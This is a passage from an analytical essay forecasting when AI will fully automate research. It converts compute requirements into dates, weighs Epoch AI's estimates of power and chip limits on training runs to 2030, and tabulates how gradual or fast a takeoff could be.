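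Erdil doesn't give a compute requirement, but arrival in 2040 wouldn't imply an extreme one. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year from now on, it would reach about 1e37 FLOP by the start of 2040, ten times Davidson's original estimate of the requirement. Someone who accepts that AI has already automated a good deal of research could still defend 2040 if they think the compute gap between partial and full automation is wide and growth will slow.

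The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who writes about AI as a normal technology with Sayash Kapoor, argues that automating tasks is several steps away from automating research. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. Narayanan expects that even when AI can do every task that somebody can specify, people will still do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to write down, and that this work will limit how fast everything else can go.

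Narayanan thinks that task lists leave out the hardest part of the work. If so, automating 100% of the listed tasks would fall short of full automation, which includes everything people are paid to do. This is a good reason to distrust an automation curve fitted to task lists. But in September Narayanan also doubted that automating tasks would speed up progress, and METR's result two months later is evidence that it has done so at Anthropic.

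Researchers at Epoch AI are closer to the middle. Six models were given 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) sum up the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet". Hong and colleagues report that AI failed every task when Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February, but that he still predicted this would change by the end of the decade.

Naam takes the short horizons inside OpenAI and Google as evidence of a wide and growing gap, since OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Greenblatt thinks the gap is smaller. He estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are only 2 or 3 times shorter than on METR's tests, and he does not see that factor growing rapidly. On tasks that are cheap and easy to check, he thinks horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's tests, while he had expected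 them to be 4 times longer. If both estimates are right, horizons on easily checked work are at least 40 times as long as on ordinary work at the same companies, which also suggests a wide gap.

The recent record favours the shorter forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasters with the best records in geopolitics did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. But this record covers only partial automation, and a forecaster who believed in a wide gap between partial and full automation could have predicted all of it correctly and still expect the last tasks not to be automated until 2040.

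Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This may be a sensible position for the next two years. He also points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

### Requirements as dates

The simplest way to compare these views is to convert their compute requirements into dates. The next table starts from 1.4e29 effective FLOP at the end of 2026 and uses two growth rates. The faster rate is 12-fold a year. The slower is fourfold a year, which would result if physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each doubled every year.

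The takeoff times are for the whole economy. The automated share of the economy's tasks is still between 1% and 20% on Davidson's curve, so takeoff makes up between two thirds and all of the time remaining until full automation.

| Requirement | Remaining distance | Full automation, 12-fold growth | Takeoff, 12-fold growth | Full automation, fourfold growth | Takeoff, fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
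| 1e31 | 1.9 OOM | September 2028 | 1.1–1.7 years | Early 2030 | 2.1–3.1 years |
| 2e32 | 3.2 OOM | End of 2029 | 1.9–2.9 years | Spring 2032 | 3.5–5.2 years |
| 1e35 | 5.9 OOM | Mid-2032 | 3.6–5.4 years | Autumn 2036 | 6.5–9.7 years |

Going from the lowest requirement to the highest delays full automation by less than four years at the faster growth rate and by more than six at the slower one. The effective compute of current models matters less than the requirement or the growth rate. If they have only 1e28 effective FLOP, every date at 12-fold growth is about a year later. If they have 1e31, the top of the plausible range, the first row can't be right, because full automation would already be possible.

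Both rates may be too slow. The AI Futures Model assumes that each OOM of effective compute adds the same number of points to the capabilities index. If the index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and that pace applies to the best models in general, effective compute is growing by about 2 OOM a year. At that rate, it would reach 1e31 in November 2027, 2e32 in the summer of 2028 and 1e35 in late 2029. Full automation would therefore arrive in 2027 only if it requires no more than about 1.6e31, or if growth accelerates further during the year.

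### How large training runs can get by 2030

Growth at 12-fold a year requires physical compute to keep growing about fourfold. In 2024, Epoch AI examined what could stop this and concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated how large a run each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in physical FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 |
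| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Supply of chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Delays within the computation | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Power is the tightest constraint. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's, but Epoch AI expected better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs to keep the increase in power to about 200-fold. The run would still need around 6 gigawatts, compared with 27 megawatts for Llama. The last constraint is that a training run has to do many operations one after another, and adding chips can speed up that sequence only to a certain point.

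Developers are roughly on schedule to reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030. Getting there takes growth of 4.5 times a year from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, or 3.5 times a year from Nesov's guess of 1.3e27 for Mythos 5. It is unclear whether training runs have kept growing since early 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, guessed in February that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, though they stressed how uncertain this was.

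To compare Epoch AI's figure with the requirements, we convert it to effective compute. Algorithmic gains of 3x a year from the start of 2022 to the end of 2030 multiply effective compute by about 20,000, so 2e29 physical FLOP is about 4e33 effective FLOP. That is well above a requirement of 1e31 or 2e32. If physical compute grew as slowly as Kwa assumes, the run would use about 1.8e28 physical FLOP, or 3.5e32 effective FLOP, which is still enough for the 2e32 requirement.

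A requirement of 1e35 would take a physical run of 5e30 FLOP at the end of 2030. This is 25 times what Epoch AI considered feasible and more than its highest estimate of what power supplies would allow. Full automation would have to wait for better algorithms or more construction in the 2030s. If growth fell from 12-fold to fourfold a year after 2030, the date in the table would move from mid-2032 to mid-2033, and the date for a higher requirement would move by more. Limits on power and chips therefore affect forecasts with a high requirement more, which is one reason their dates spread so far into the future.

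### An early start with a fast or a slow finish

AI research shows the effect of the gap more clearly than the economy does, because AI may already have passed the 20% point there. Suppose it did so at 3e28 effective FLOP, in the spring of 2026. The three requirements then imply gaps of 2.5, 3.8 and 6.5 OOM. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year and each OOM adds the same number of percentage points, the automated shares are:

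| End of | Requirement 1e31 | Requirement 2e32 | Requirement 1e35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| 2027 | 75% | 57% | 41% |
| 2028 | 100% | 79% | 55% |
| 2030 | 100% | 100% | 81% |

With the low requirement, takeoff lasts 2.3 years, and more than half of it falls between now and the autumn of 2028. With the high requirement, it lasts 6 years, and for most of that time AI does a substantial part of research while people do the rest.

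Early automation therefore doesn't by itself imply a fast takeoff. On Davidson's original settings, with a requirement of 1e36 and a gap of 4 OOM, 12-fold annual growth would bring AI to a 20% share in the summer of 2029 and full automation in the spring of 2033. In the last column of the table, AI reaches 20% three years earlier than on Davidson's settings, but full automation comes less than a year earlier. A forecaster who moves from Davidson's settings to those in the last column should expect much more partial automation in the next few years and a slower takeoff.

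The cases should become easier to tell apart during 2027. The shares of tasks automated differ by 13 percentage points at the end of 2026 and by 34 a year later. Under Amdahl's law, labour uplift would then be about 4 with the low requirement and 1.7 with the high one, compared with 1.7 and 1.4 now. If AI speeds up its own development, the shares will diverge sooner, because AI does more of the research with the low requirement.
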